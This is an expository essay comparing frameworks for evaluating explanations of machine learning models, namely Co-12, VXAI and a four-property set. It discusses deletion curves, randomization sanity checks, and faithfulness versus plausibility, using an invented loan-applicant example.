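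Covariates are input features, and covariate complexity is a problem when people can't tell what the features mean. Many language models represent each word as a long list of numbers. An explanation that gives high importance to the 47th number could be correct but useless, which is why LIME's explanations of text refer to words. For prototypes, an evaluator can take the ten image patches most similar to each one and measure purity, the share that show the same labelled part, such as a beak. Nauta and Seifert report a purity of up to 93% on a set of bird photographs for PIP-Net, a part-prototype model that Nauta helped to develop. People can also judge purity by looking for the odd patch out in a group. Participants in one such experiment were right 97% to 99% of the time, and Nauta and Seifert suspect the task was too easy.

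### Presentation

ProtoPNet also does badly on compactness, since researchers found that more than 200 of its prototypes were identical or visually similar to others. Compactness is among the easiest properties to measure. Evaluators count the features in an attribution, the rules in a list or the steps along a path through a decision tree, and some also measure how much the parts repeat each other. But a compact explanation is not always clear. Nauta and Seifert imagine a classifier that detects whether a picture contains a sun or a dog. A single prototype that responds to both would be as compact as possible but harder to understand than two separate prototypes.

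An explanation with good composition uses suitable terminology and a suitable format, and it isn't circular. "We refused your application because it did not meet our criteria for approval" fails because it is circular. The most direct test is to show people the same content in different formats, such as a table and a decision tree, and compare how well they understand it. Nauta and colleagues found only one kind of automated test, which measures how realistic a generated image or text is. Realism covers only a small part of composition, since a fluent text can still be circular.

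A statement of 99% certainty about an applicant unlike anyone in the training data would probably fail on the property of confidence. Many classifiers convert their raw scores to probabilities with a formula called softmax, which tends to produce overconfident figures, perhaps even for unfamiliar inputs. If an explanation states its own margin of uncertainty, an evaluator can mask features, record how far the output moves, and check whether the stated uncertainty matches. Nauta and colleagues found only two papers that tested the accuracy of confidence information.

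### User

A counterfactual explanation that requires a refused loan applicant to become younger fails on context because she can't act on it, even though it may be true of the model. One measure gives each feature a penalty that reflects how hard it is to change. Age gets an infinite penalty, and raising income by 5,000 gets a smaller one than raising it by 50,000. Someone has to set these penalties from knowledge of the subject, and they will not suit every user, since one applicant may easily clear a £10,000 debt that another cannot. Evaluators can also ask users directly whether an explanation is useful. In a study with 15 participants that Nauta and Seifert describe, people found only 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes totally useful for identifying the class, and 20% for ProtoTree, a similar model built as a decision tree.

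Evaluators often measure coherence by comparing an explanation with what a person marked as important. For a picture of an animal, they can divide the area where the highlighted region and the animal's outline overlap by the total area the two cover. The heatmap that highlighted snow behind the husky would score close to zero on this measure, even though it correctly showed what the classifier was using.

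An explanation is controllable if the user can change it. The refused applicant may want an explanation that ignores her time in her current job because she is about to leave it, but she can't get one from a printed letter. Interactive systems can give users more control, and an evaluator can measure how much the explanations improve after users give feedback. Evaluators can also check whether later explanations add topics that interest the user and drop topics that don't.

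### One test, three properties

Some tests give evidence about several properties at once. In incremental deletion, the evaluator removes features one at a time, starting with the one the explanation ranks as most important, and records the model's output after each removal. Plotting the output against the number of features removed gives a deletion curve, which should fall quickly if the explanation ranks the features correctly.

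Suppose a classifier like the one trained on snowy wolves gives a photograph of a husky a score of 0.90 for "wolf". It predicts "wolf" at 0.5 or above and "husky" below that. The evaluator divides the photograph into six regions. An explanation ranks all six and highlights the top three, which are all snow. For comparison, the evaluator also deletes regions in many random orders and averages the scores. All of these numbers are invented:

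| Regions deleted | Score for "wolf", explanation's order | Score for "wolf", random order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The gap between the two columns of scores is the evidence about correctness, and it shows that the explanation is much better than chance at finding the regions the classifier uses. Deleting the top-ranked region lowers the score by 0.30, while deleting a random region lowers it by 0.10 on average. The area under the whole curve is about 0.30 for the explanation's order and 0.51 for random order, on a scale where a constant score of 1 would give an area of 1.

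Output-completeness depends only on the row where the evaluator has deleted everything the explanation highlights. After those three deletions, the score is 0.15 and the decision has changed to "husky", so the highlighted regions were enough to account for "wolf". For compactness, the evaluator can count the deletions needed to change the decision. Here two are enough, because they lower the score to 0.40. Nauta and colleagues prefer a low count because people can take in a small set of features at once.

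An explanation can get a good result on one of the three properties and a poor result on another. Suppose a second explanation ranks the regions in the same order but highlights only the first. Its curve is identical, so the evidence about correctness is the same. But deleting the highlighted region leaves a score of 0.60, and the classifier still predicts "wolf", so this explanation is not output-complete. A third explanation highlights the whole photograph and gives every region equal importance. It is output-complete because deleting the whole photograph changes the decision. But its ranking is no better than chance, so its curve would look like the random column.

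The curve depends only on the order of the regions, so it can't show whether the importance numbers are right. An evaluator can check those by deleting each region separately and comparing its importance with the change in output. The count of two deletions also depends partly on the classifier, since a classifier that relied on snow in five regions could need more deletions even if the explanation were perfect.

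Deletion also produces unnatural pictures, as Sundararajan and colleagues found, and every remedy has a drawback. Researchers can retrain the model on pictures with the same parts missing, but then they are no longer testing the original model. They can fill the gap with realistic content from another network, but the shape of the deleted area can still reveal the class. For part-prototype models, the evaluator has to delete every copy of a part, because a prototype for a car tyre will still match if three of the four tyres remain.

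### Why passing the randomization check does not establish correctness

The parameter randomization check changes the model while keeping the input the same. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced it for heatmaps of image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's learned parameters with random values, layer by layer from the output back towards the input, and compared the new heatmap with the original after each step.

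When Adebayo and colleagues randomized parts of the network, the heatmaps from the plain gradient and GradCAM changed. Those from Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM stayed almost the same however much of the network was randomized. The result for integrated gradients depended on how the heatmaps were compared. After several stages of randomization, the outline of a bird was still visible, but the pattern of positive and negative values no longer matched the original.

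An explanation must pass the check to be correct, because a correct explanation has to change when the calculation it describes changes. The lender's model has weights of 2 for income, 1 for years in the job and −3 for debt. If the lender replaced these weights with random numbers and the applicant received exactly the same explanation, that explanation could not have depended on the weights.

An explanation can depend on the weights and still be wrong, so passing this test is not sufficient. For example, a method could report every weight with its sign reversed, giving −2 for income, −1 for years in the job and 3 for debt. It would pass because its output would change whenever the weights changed, but it would wrongly imply that borrowing more would help the applicant.

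An explanation can even pass the check without any connection to the model. The check is usually scored by the similarity between the two heatmaps, with lower similarity being better. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that, under mild conditions, unrelated random noise achieves the lowest expected similarity. A method that drew fresh noise each time would get an excellent score, and methods with noisy heatmaps have an advantage over methods with cleaner ones.

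Binder and colleagues also give reasons not to expect explanations to change too much after randomization. If the lower layers of a network do not respond to part of a picture, such as the surface of a lake, no later layer can respond to it. A faithful heatmap should therefore leave the lake blank both before and after the upper layers are randomized. Some networks also have connections that carry signals past a randomized layer. In ResNet-34, one such network, the outputs before and after randomizing a layer remained clearly correlated, so the explanations should have remained similar too.

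A method therefore needs to pass the randomization check only when the randomization changes what the model does, and how much the explanation changes is a poor basis for ranking methods. Guided Backprop did badly on the check but clearly beat several gradient-based methods when Binder and colleagues covered parts of the picture and measured the effect on the output. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results also depend on the task. Guided Backprop passed when each picture contained two objects and only one determined the label.

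Researchers have since applied the same idea to scores for explanations of language models. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of many components. Researchers hope each component stands for a concept people would recognise. A language model then writes a description of each component. The description scores well if a language model can use it to identify the words that activate the component.

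Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, calculated these scores for trained language models and for versions with random weights, and found similar scores in many settings, especially for larger models. The descriptions may have been accurate, since components from the randomized models tended to respond to one or a few specific words, which are easy to describe. But a high score was not evidence that the language model had learned anything.

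In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized the explanation method instead. They fixed parts of the autoencoder at or near random values and trained the rest. The best of these restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder.

### The argument for degrees

The case for a profile is that quality has several parts, each of which is a matter of degree. Nauta and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators use several tests that together cover as many of the twelve properties as possible, and report a result for each.

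*Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) supports both claims. It describes a model that answered a question correctly and then selected facts to support its answer. The model chose some of the right facts, but it also included an irrelevant one about the size of a place called Ghanzi and left out the fact that contained the answer. "Partly correct" describes this explanation better than either "correct" or "incorrect". The paper also argues that faithfulness and plausibility can vary independently, so one score can't capture both.

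Korznikov and colleagues provide some of the clearest evidence that explanations can score alike on one property and differ widely on another. They generated artificial data from 3,200 known features and trained four designs of sparse autoencoder on it. In the more realistic of their two settings, all four designs reproduced the data about equally well, scoring around 0.71, where 1 is perfect. But one design recovered 43% of the true features, while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%. In Co-12 terms, reproducing the data is closest to output-completeness and recovering the features is closest to correctness, so an evaluator who checked only output-completeness would have missed the difference.

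Nauta and colleagues suggest presenting the results as a radar chart or a set of consumer labels. A radar chart has one spoke for each property. The evaluator marks each score on its spoke, with higher scores further from the centre, and joins the marks. Someone choosing between two explanation methods could see at a glance that one is more correct and the other more compact.

The shape can mislead, though, because readers tend to treat its area as a total. Suppose a chart has four spokes at right angles, and an explanation scores 1 on two properties and 0 on the other two. If the two high scores are on neighbouring spokes, the shape is a triangle with an area of 0.5. If they are on opposite spokes, it is a straight line with no area. Reordering the spokes can therefore change the area without changing any of the scores. A row of labels or a table does not have this problem.

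### Which steps hold

The claim that quality has several parts is the strongest step in the argument. The husky heatmap is enough to establish it, because the heatmap is correct but implausible. *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods* (Löfström, Hammar and Johansson, 2022) reviewed 15 surveys and described it as generally accepted that evaluation has several dimensions.

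Some of the properties are difficult to separate in practice, although XAIB, a software benchmark for explanation methods that adopts Co-12 as its framework, describes them as aspects that evaluators can measure independently. Ten of the 29 automated tests that Nauta and colleagues list can bear on more than one property. One example is the purity score for prototypes. A prototype that always responds to the same texture may be easy to understand, but it will score badly if the people who labelled the pictures marked only body parts. The score therefore partly measures coherence, which is agreement with human expectations.

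Other properties are linked by definition. A counterfactual explanation that changes nothing in the input is as compact as possible, but it has no contrastivity because it doesn't lead to a different outcome. So the twelve entries in a profile may not all be independent.

The claim that every property comes in degrees also needs qualifying. Size and the height of a deletion curve clearly do. Determinism, which is part of consistency, is closer to yes or no, because an explanation method either can give different results for the same input or it can't. Nauta and colleagues say that determinism is usually a design choice that authors discuss only in words. Nauta and Seifert add that programmers can remove most of the randomness from part-prototype models if they accept slower computation.

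Controllability likewise depends first on whether the user can do anything to the explanation. Nauta and Seifert describe confidence as "mostly a tick mark". But each of these properties can also be measured by degree. An evaluator can measure how much two runs differ, how much user feedback helps, and how accurate a stated probability is. These properties can still go into a graded profile, as long as the evaluator reports a missing feature as missing. Otherwise, a user couldn't tell whether a score of zero for confidence means that the explanation gives no probability or that it gives a useless one.

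Some properties may hold by design, which makes a graded score uninformative. For example, a part-prototype model makes its predictions with the same prototypes that it shows the user, so Nauta and Seifert count its classification process as correct and its explanations as output-complete without any test. They make an exception for the procedure that draws the prototypes as pictures, which evaluators still need to test because it can highlight the wrong part of an image.

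### Whether a profile needs minimum standards

A profile shows which of two explanations is better on each property, but both may be too poor to use. Löfström and colleagues looked for threshold values in the 15 surveys and found none for any criterion. They point out that one method may help people recognise a model's mistakes more than another does, but neither may help enough. They say each researcher decides when a result is sufficient.

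Nauta and colleagues also want explanation methods to meet minimum standards, as they say predictive models do. This is compatible with their view that quality is a matter of degree, just as an exam marked from 0 to 100 can have a pass mark of 50. But minimum standards bring back a yes-or-no verdict for each property that has a threshold, and someone has to decide which properties need a threshold and where to set it.

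Some tests have an obvious minimum. If an explanation ranks features no better than chance on a deletion curve, the test gives no evidence that the explanation reflects the model. Adebayo and colleagues intended their checks for rejecting methods before anyone uses them, and a method whose heatmap stays the same after complete randomization should be rejected. A counterfactual that requires the applicant to become younger is useless to her, however well it does on other measures.

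Most of the other properties have no such natural cut-off. Counting the features doesn't show whether five is too many for a loan applicant, and the answer may differ for a loan officer. Even with the deletion curve, beating a random order is a very low standard. In the invented example, an area of 0.45 would beat the random order's 0.51, but a lender would still have to decide whether the explanation was good enough to use in telling applicants why it had refused them.

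## The view that a smaller set of measurable properties is enough

A lender can't set a pass mark for its explanations until it can compute their scores. Two research groups have drawn up shorter lists of properties that an evaluator can compute without asking users. Subhash and colleagues at Harvard use four, and Dembinsky and colleagues at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence use seven in a framework called VXAI.

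One reason to include only properties with formulas is to save money on user studies. Subhash and colleagues want developers to work out which properties a task requires, compute them for many explanation methods, and pay for user studies of only the promising methods. They also say that precise formulas let them unify Nauta and colleagues' twelve properties into four.

### Four properties and their formulas

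Almost all the formulas Subhash and colleagues collected fell into four categories: robustness (stability), faithfulness, complexity and homogeneity. Homogeneity means that explanations do equally well on a property such as faithfulness for different groups of people.

These four properties only partly overlap with the twelve in Co-12, so they do not unify them. They cover most of the Co-12 properties that researchers know how to compute, but leave out composition, context and controllability. They also add homogeneity, which Co-12 lacks because Nauta and colleagues treat fairness as outside their scope.

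One formula for robustness, max-sensitivity, finds the largest change in an explanation when the input moves by no more than a distance r:

max-sensitivity = largest ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖ over every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r

E(x) is the list of attributions for the input x. The double bars mean straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. With zero as the reference, the refused applicant's attributions are +6 for income, +2 for time in the job and −3 for debt. If r is 0.1, her income or debt can change by up to £1,000, or her time in the job by about five weeks. An extra £1,000 of income raises the income attribution from 6 to 6.2. An extra £1,000 of debt moves the debt attribution from −3 to −3.3, a change of 0.3, and no other change within the limit has a larger effect. Her max-sensitivity is therefore 0.3, which is small compared with the length of the whole explanation,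 √(6² + 2² + 3²) = 7.

A method that reports only the most important feature can do much worse. Suppose another applicant earns £30,100, has been in her job for six years and owes £10,000. Her income gets 6.02 and her time in the job gets 6, so the method reports income. If she earned £200 less, it would report time in the job instead, and the explanation would jump by about 8.5.

These scores also depend on the scale of the attributions. If a method multiplied every attribution by 100, the refused applicant's max-sensitivity would be 30, though the explanation would contain the same information. Subhash and colleagues note that this makes methods hard to compare, and describe an alternative that uses percentage changes.

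They describe complexity as mental effort, but the formulas they found mostly measure size. One, from Bhatt and colleagues, uses entropy, which is higher when importance is spread more evenly over the features. The evaluator ignores the minus signs, converts each attribution to a share p of the total, and combines the shares:

complexity = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₙ ln pₙ)

The refused applicant's attributions have sizes of 6, 2 and 3, so their shares of the total of 11 are 0.55, 0.18 and 0.27, and the complexity is 0.99. With three features, complexity ranges from 0, when one feature has the whole total, to 1.10, when all three have equal shares. With the average applicant as the reference, her attributions are −2, −2 and 0, and the complexity falls to 0.69. The explanation looks simpler partly because it gives no importance to debt.

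Subhash and colleagues warn that entropy may not match what people find complex. For example, an explanation could list 100 features, with 95% of the total importance on one feature and the rest divided equally among the other 99. Its complexity would be 0.43, so by this formula it is simpler than an explanation with two equally important features.

To measure homogeneity, an evaluator has to choose another property and compare its scores across groups. Balagopalan and colleagues, whose formulas Subhash and colleagues adopt, use faithfulness. If F(g) is the faithfulness score for group g, then:

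mean faithfulness gap = average of |F(g) − F(h)| over all pairs of groups g and h

Suppose a surrogate agrees with the lender's model for 95% of applicants under 30, 85% of those aged 30 to 59 and 80% of those aged 60 or over. The gaps between each pair of groups are 10, 15 and 5 percentage points, averaging 10. The surrogate disagrees with the model for 20% of the oldest group, four times the rate for the youngest.

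A surrogate can have a gap of zero and still match the model poorly. One that agreed with the model for only 60% of every group would have perfect homogeneity. Subhash and colleagues also cite evidence that equal performance across groups can leave people collectively worse off.

### Seven properties and a test for inclusion

Dembinsky and colleagues compared earlier lists of properties and applied three conditions. A property must belong to the explanation, not the underlying model. It must be quantifiable in principle, even if only through a proxy. It should also be as independent as possible of the other properties.

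Their seven properties are parsimony (conciseness), plausibility, coverage (whether every input or output has an explanation), fidelity (how accurately the explanation reflects the model's reasoning), continuity, consistency (whether repeating the method gives the same result) and efficiency (speed and the range of models a method can explain). The table shows what happens to each Co-12 property. The matches with the four-property set are based on its definitions.

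| Co-12 property | Place among the seven | Closest match among the four |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Fidelity | Faithfulness |
| Completeness | Fidelity | Faithfulness |
| Consistency | Consistency, for repeated runs only | Robustness to a method's settings |
| Continuity | Continuity | Robustness |
| Contrastivity | Plausibility | No clear match |
| Covariate complexity | Parsimony | Complexity |
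| Compactness | Parsimony | Complexity |
| Composition | None: it concerns format | None |
| Confidence | None: it is extra information | None |
| Context | None: it depends on the individual user | None |
| Coherence | Plausibility | None: not considered a real property |
| Controllability | None: it requires user interaction | None |
| *Not in Co-12* | Coverage and efficiency | Homogeneity |

Some of the mergers lose information. Parsimony in VXAI covers only brevity. An explanation that named only the 47th number in a language model's representation of a word would be brief but would still fail on covariate complexity.

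Placing contrastivity under plausibility is also questionable. If a method gives the same heatmap for "cat" and "dog" even though the model uses different parts of the picture for each, at least one heatmap is wrong about the model, which is a failure of fidelity regardless of what people expected to see.

The two shorter lists differ on whether to include plausibility. Dembinsky and colleagues include it because people more easily accept and interpret explanations that fit their expectations. Subhash and colleagues argue that an explanation is implausible either because it is unfaithful, a problem faithfulness already covers, or because the model is doing something strange, in which case the explanation has succeeded by exposing it. The husky heatmap supports their argument because it is implausible but correct.

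Researchers also place the same test under different properties. Adebayo and colleagues proposed shuffling the labels in the training data, training a new model on them and checking that its explanations differ from the original model's. Nauta and colleagues list this as a test of contrastivity, and Dembinsky and colleagues list it under fidelity. Subhash and colleagues discuss it under robustness, even though a larger change in the explanations is better in this test. A reader comparing three evaluations could easily miss that their results come from the same test.

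The additions to VXAI are not entirely new. Nauta and colleagues already mention coverage, but as one way to measure output-completeness rather than as a separate property. Suppose the lender explains its model with two rules, which approve anyone who earns at least £40,000 and refuse anyone who earns £20,000 or less. For five applicants who earn £20,000, £30,000, £40,000, £50,000 and £60,000, coverage is 80%, because neither rule applies to the one who earns £30,000. Treating coverage as a separate property makes that gap visible, but it does not show whether the rules are right about the other four applicants.

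The disagreement over efficiency is more serious. Nauta and colleagues exclude running time, which makes sense for a refused applicant, who has no reason to care whether her letter took a second or an hour to compute. But a lender choosing a method for thousands of letters does care. VXAI uses "explanation" to mean the procedure, so speed can be a property of an explanation in that sense even though it is irrelevant to judging the letter.

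Portability, the other half of efficiency, fits VXAI's conditions less well. Dembinsky and colleagues found no automated metric for it, and they call the range of models a method can explain a descriptive property of the method. But they exclude expressive power, the form an explanation takes, for being descriptive.

They also apply the independence condition unevenly. They merge correctness and completeness because the two are hard to separate, but keep consistency and continuity apart while admitting that both measure a kind of robustness. If a method gives different results each time it runs on the same applicant, its results for two similar applicants will usually differ too, so poor consistency tends to lower the continuity score. But a method can give identical results on every run and still give very different results for two applicants whose incomes differ by £200. This is a reason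 to keep both properties, and to check consistency first.

### Whether evaluators can separate correctness from completeness

Dembinsky and colleagues accept that correctness and completeness are different ideas. They argue for merging them on the grounds that a missing feature and an irrelevant one both give a false picture of the model, and that evaluators can't measure the two faults separately.

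They can when the model is known. Suppose the lender's application form has nine fields and the model uses three of them. Explanation A names only income, and explanation B names all nine.

| | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the named fields that the model uses | 100% | 33% |
| Share of the fields used by the model that the explanation names | 33% | 100% |
| Average | 67% | 67% |

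The average doesn't show that A and B suit different users. An applicant looking for something to change can rely on A, while B might lead her to change something irrelevant, such as her phone number. An auditor checking for omissions would prefer B.

Subhash and colleagues put both correctness and completeness under faithfulness, but they distinguish formulas that test for irrelevant features, such as deletion checks, from those that test for missing ones, such as preservation checks. *EXCODER* also keeps the two as separate properties.

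The argument for merging is stronger for real networks, where these checks can make one fault look like the other. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that deleting a feature may have no effect if another feature carries the same information. Suppose a model reads an applicant's salary from two fields, one annual and one monthly, and uses whichever implies the higher income. The two normally agree. An explanation that names only the annual field is correct but incomplete. If the evaluator deletes only the annual field, the model uses the monthly one and the output stays the same, so the annual field wrongly looks irrelevant. If the evaluator deletes only the monthly field, the output also stays the same, so the explanation wrongly looks complete.

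Evaluators can therefore separate the two properties when they know how the model works, as with a white-box model or carefully designed artificial data. When they have to rely on deletion, separate scores may look more precise than they are. Grouping the properties under one heading does little harm if the evaluator says which kind of error each test is meant to detect, but a single fidelity score would leave the applicant and the auditor unable to choose.

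### Whether identical outputs require identical explanations

Researchers disagree about whether explanations should be consistent across models. Sundararajan and colleagues' axiom of implementation invariance requires identical explanations for models that give identical outputs for every input. Nauta and colleagues include this requirement in consistency for methods that observe only inputs and outputs, and cite an argument that it is also desirable for methods that look inside the model. Dembinsky and colleagues leave it out because they do not expect different models to share the same reasoning.

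The answer depends on how closely the models agree and on what the explanation describes. Suppose a programmer rewrites the lender's formula:

score = 2 × (income − debt) + years in current job − debt

The new version gives every possible applicant the same score as before. An extra £10,000 of debt still lowers the score by three points, so an applicant should get the same counterfactuals from both versions, and the same attributions if the reference is the same. But an explanation of the steps inside the model should change, because only the new version calculates income minus debt, and an engineer looking for a fault would need to know that.

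Suppose every past applicant moved to their current address exactly one year before starting their current job. A second model could use years at the address, minus one, instead of years in the job. It would give every past applicant the same score as the original, but a future applicant who had just moved would get a different score. Because the models disagree about some possible applicants, the axiom does not apply, and their explanations should differ even if they describe only inputs and outputs.

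Trained networks are usually closer to this second case. Versions of a model trained from different random starting points may disagree on some inputs, so Dembinsky and colleagues are right not to require that explanations of those versions agree.

One could reply that the requirement guards against manipulation. Both reviews cite Anders and colleagues, who proved that for any classifier, someone can construct another that gives the same outputs on all the data but produces whatever explanation maps its maker wants. Dembinsky and colleagues cite this as evidence that models with the same behaviour can work very differently inside. It also suggests that a lender could switch to a model that makes the same decisions but whose explanations hide its use of age. But VXAI's definition of continuity includes resistance to deliberate changes to the model, so an evaluator can test for manipulation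 without requiring all models that behave alike to have the same explanation.

Agreement across models can also matter to someone acting on an explanation. By the time the refused applicant has raised her income to £45,000, the lender may have retrained its model. Dembinsky and colleagues describe a test that makes small changes to a model's learned weights and counts how many counterfactuals still work. They list it mainly under plausibility and caution that agreement between models does not always reflect the quality of an explanation. A counterfactual that stops working after these changes may still be true of today's model, but the applicant would be better off with one that keeps working.

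### What the shorter lists leave out

Confidence is probably the smallest loss among the four properties that VXAI drops. Dembinsky and colleagues argue that a confidence figure is itself an explanation, and if so, evaluators can judge it by the same seven properties. Nauta and colleagues partly support this, because they list one test, whether stated uncertainty is accurate, under both correctness and confidence.

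VXAI also keeps part of the context property through its actionability test, which measures the share of counterfactuals that respect limits such as a fixed age. But someone has to set those limits in advance, and they will not suit every applicant.

Dropping composition is a more serious loss. The lender could send the refused applicant a letter that reads "x1: +6, x2: +2, x3: −3" or one that reads "Your income added 6 points, your time in the job added 2, and your debt took away 3." The applicant can understand only the second letter, but both contain the same attributions, so an evaluator who computed VXAI's seven properties from those attributions would give them the same scores.

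Dembinsky and colleagues say that composition is not measurable and that proxies can't capture context. Yet for each of the four properties that VXAI drops, Nauta and colleagues list at least one test that doesn't need a user study. For context, evaluators can simulate a user study by designing an artificial dataset that lets a program measure how useful the explanations would be for a user's task. The paper that introduced LIME used this approach. Controllability is a weaker example, because its test usually needs a person to give feedback.

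A test may not measure the right thing. Subhash and colleagues leave properties that depend on people to user studies because they think only user studies can truly measure them, not because they consider these properties unimportant. They also argue that a computable property can sometimes help with one that isn't on the list. In a user study they cite, people found it harder to verify a model's output when its rule-based explanation was more complex. A developer could therefore make explanations easier to verify by reducing their complexity, although this would not fix the letter in which income is called "x1".

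Dembinsky and colleagues likewise say that automated scores can't replace studies of whether an explanation helps people in practice. But evaluators may treat a short list as complete. Nauta and colleagues found roughly 180 papers that introduced an explanation method and evaluated it quantitatively, and 73 of them measured only one of the twelve properties, most often coherence. Dropping composition and context from the list would probably give researchers even less reason to test them.

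## Whether faithfulness or the user's purpose should come first

An evaluator who can test only one property has to decide which matters most. Researchers who have measured only one have most often chosen coherence, or plausibility. Some researchers think that is close to the worst choice, because an explanation people like that misdescribes the model is worse than none. They would test faithfulness first. Others would start with the person who receives the explanation and the task she has to do. They see every property, including faithfulness, as a proxy for whether the explanation helps her do that task.

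### The case for faithfulness

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion paper about language models, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that evaluators should test faithfulness separately from plausibility, which they define as how convincing an explanation is to people. They describe systems in which an extra component, trained on human-written reasons, writes a reason for each output. These reasons tend to be plausible because they imitate human ones, but nothing guarantees that they reflect how the model reached its output.

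Their example of the danger is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that she takes to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here. If the explanation looked absurd, she would have reason to discount the prediction, and if she had no explanation, she would at least know that the prediction was unexplained.

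How convincing people find an explanation is a poor guide to whether the model is right. In *HIVE* (2021), a study of visual explanations, participants found 60% of the explanations for incorrect predictions convincing. Some of those explanations may still have been faithful, since a model can make a mistake for reasons that look sensible.

Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want to keep human opinion out of tests of faithfulness. Anyone who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation's faithfulness would not need the explanation. Human annotations are also unsuitable, because they record what the model should have done, and an explanation must describe the model correctly even when it does something else. Many researchers do not follow this advice. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 15 of the 34 respondents had compared explanations with expert knowledge. In their review,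 Dembinsky and colleagues found 119 publications that proposed ways of comparing explanations with a known answer, more than for any other group of metrics. Some of these methods use artificial data with the answer built in, but Dembinsky and colleagues warn that scores based on human annotations tend to reflect plausibility.

Jacovi and Goldberg do not accept design as proof of faithfulness either. Nauta and Seifert count the classification process of part-prototype models as correct without a test, but Jacovi and Goldberg would treat its correctness as a claim to verify. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of attention weights, the numbers that many language models use to combine information from different words. Some researchers had regarded these weights as a built-in explanation, but later work cast doubt on that view.

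Their most contentious rule is that better performance by users is not evidence of faithfulness. For example, a system could answer questions and highlight the words that supposedly mattered. Suppose it highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users will trust the sensible-looking highlights and doubt the odd ones, so they will make better decisions even though every explanation is false.

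The highlights in a system like this are useful only as a warning that the answer may be wrong. A developer who could build it could instead print "this answer is probably wrong", which would help users just as much without misleading them about the model.

### How faithful is faithful enough

Jacovi and Goldberg do not demand perfect faithfulness. They found that researchers usually treated it as a yes-or-no property and looked for a counterexample, relying on one of three assumptions:

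- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method fails if it explains two such models differently.
- A model makes similar decisions about similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. A method fails if its explanations of those decisions differ.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently. A heatmap fails if deleting the highlighted part leaves the decision unchanged.

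None of these assumptions is safe to make. The lender's rewritten formula gives each applicant the same score as the original but calculates it in different steps, which violates the first assumption. The model that reads salary from two fields violates the third, because the effect of deleting one field depends on whether the other is still there.

Even with better assumptions, counterexamples would be easy to find, because an explanation simpler than the model has to leave something out and so won't match the model on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and ask researchers to work out when a method is faithful enough to be useful. The answer might depend on the model, the task and the input. For example, a method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering.

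The surrogate rule that approves anyone earning at least £40,000 shows how the second possibility could work. The rule is not strictly faithful, because it approves some applicants whom the lender's model refuses. But it always matches the model for applicants who owe £10,000 and have been in their jobs for three years. Their debt takes away three points and their time in the job adds three, leaving two points for each £10,000 of income, so they reach the required 8 points at exactly £40,000. The rule also gives the right reason why one member of this group was approved and another refused, because only their incomes differ. The lender could use the rule only in letters to these applicants.

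### Content first, then simplification

A faithful explanation still has to be readable. In *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, Herman (2017) proposes building a descriptive explanation first, then altering it into a persuasive one in a separate step. A descriptive explanation matches the model as closely as its format allows, while a persuasive one gives up some of that match to suit its users.

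For example, a developer could fit a decision tree 40 levels deep to a model's outputs and then cut off everything below level 10. A tree with 10 levels of yes-or-no questions has at most 1,024 end points, whereas one with 40 could have about a trillion. Working in this order lets the developer measure how much agreement with the model is lost by simplifying. If the deep tree agrees with the model on 98% of cases and the short one on 91%, she can decide whether a loss of seven percentage points is acceptable.

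A developer who tuned the short tree directly on users' reactions would not have that figure. She might also favour an explanation that matches users' mistaken expectations, because, as Herman notes, people better understand and trust models that match what they expect. Researchers then publish and copy the methods that did best in user studies, which spreads the bias.

Herman's alternative is to write the user's expectations into the formula that the explanation method minimises. In a simple version for one applicant, the method would choose the predicted score p that minimises:

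(model's score − p)² + C × (user's expected score − p)²

C runs from 0 to 1 and represents how far the user trusts her own judgement over the explanation. Suppose a loan officer expected the refused applicant, whose score is 5, to score 8. With C at 0, the best p is the true score, 5. It rises to 6 with C at 0.5 and to 6.5 with C at 1. The explanation still moves away from the truth, but anyone who reads the formula can see how far and why. Herman accepts that measuring what users know is expensive and that the formula will miss some of what influences them.

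Neither proposal guarantees faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. The descriptive step maximises only agreement with the model's outputs, so an evaluator would still have to test whether the deep tree reflects how the model reaches them.

Dembinsky and colleagues roughly rank all seven of their properties. Fidelity, their term for faithfulness, comes first, because without it an explanation could be completely arbitrary. Consistency and continuity follow, then parsimony and plausibility, with coverage and efficiency as a bonus. They advise that, when in doubt, fidelity is the most critical property for trustworthiness, although parsimony is often the most practical consideration for making an explanation accessible. They also say that some uses justify a different order or dropping some properties. The ranking is therefore a default for evaluators who don't know what an explanation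 is for, though one could object that they should find out its purpose.

### The case for starting from the task

Subhash and colleagues avoid calling properties evaluation metrics, because for them the ultimate measure is how well an explanation helps someone perform a task.

Their loan applicant mainly needs a list with no false items, and their scientist mainly needs one with no omissions. The applicant may also lack the time or inclination to work through a long list, while the scientist can spend much longer on it.

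Suppose an explanation lists all ten features that a model uses, along with 20 irrelevant ones. A scientist who can rule out each irrelevant feature in an hour will spend 20 hours doing so, but she will end up with all ten features that the model uses. For an applicant who will pick one item and act on it, two-thirds of the choices are useless.

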